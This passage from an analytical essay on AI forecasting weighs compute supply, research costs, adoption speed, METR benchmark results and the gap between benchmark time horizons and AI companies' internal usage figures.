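As with any clause about war, the omission matters little in a forecast for 2027 and much more in one for ten years ahead. The damage would also take time to appear, because installed chips would keep running. If computing capacity had been tripling every year and the war stopped deliveries, capacity a year later would be a third of the forecast level, but no lower than when the war began.

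Cost could also cause a shortage. According to dprkay, AI spending by the heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each at list prices. Five more doublings at that rate would take six months and bring it to $240,000 a day each. Even if the true cost were a tenth of the list price, spending could not grow that fast for long, so anyone who extends the gains in research speed has to assume they can continue without that growth.

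### Who sets the pace?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that capability is the trend to watch. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will transform society and that models will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how soon people and organisations change their habits, rules and ways of working. Simple arithmetic supports their view where adoption is slow. If an ability takes one year to develop and nine years to spread, doubling the speed of development brings its full effect forward by only six months.

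Predictions about AI's effects on work have done worse than predictions about test scores. Of the five well-known forecasts that the AI Forecast Ledger had settled by August 2026, only the one about an Olympiad medal came true. The four that failed included predictions that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases chosen for their fame are weak evidence, but Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, also finds no large effect so far on output or employment.

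Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended work, and METR's latest tests support them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the designs useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Coding and mathematics may have advanced fastest because reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer.

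Evidence from inside the AI companies is similar. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the benchmark trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. He calculates that the trend implied an 80%-reliability horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, while the companies' figures imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. When he compares the same models on both scales, the gap is smaller but still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

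Part of the gap may come from requests that no worker could fulfil. Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible, however short they are. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With β at 1, that cuts its measured horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If more than 20% were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon. Impossible requests could account for much of the difference in level, but not for slower growth unless they were becoming more common.

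The case for slow adoption is weakest inside the AI laboratories, which have few outside customers to persuade before they use a new model in their own research. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this research from speeding up further over the next year. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. Their forecast and that of Lifland and colleagues could therefore both come true for a time, with models improving faster every few months while hospitals, courts and most firms change at their usual speed.
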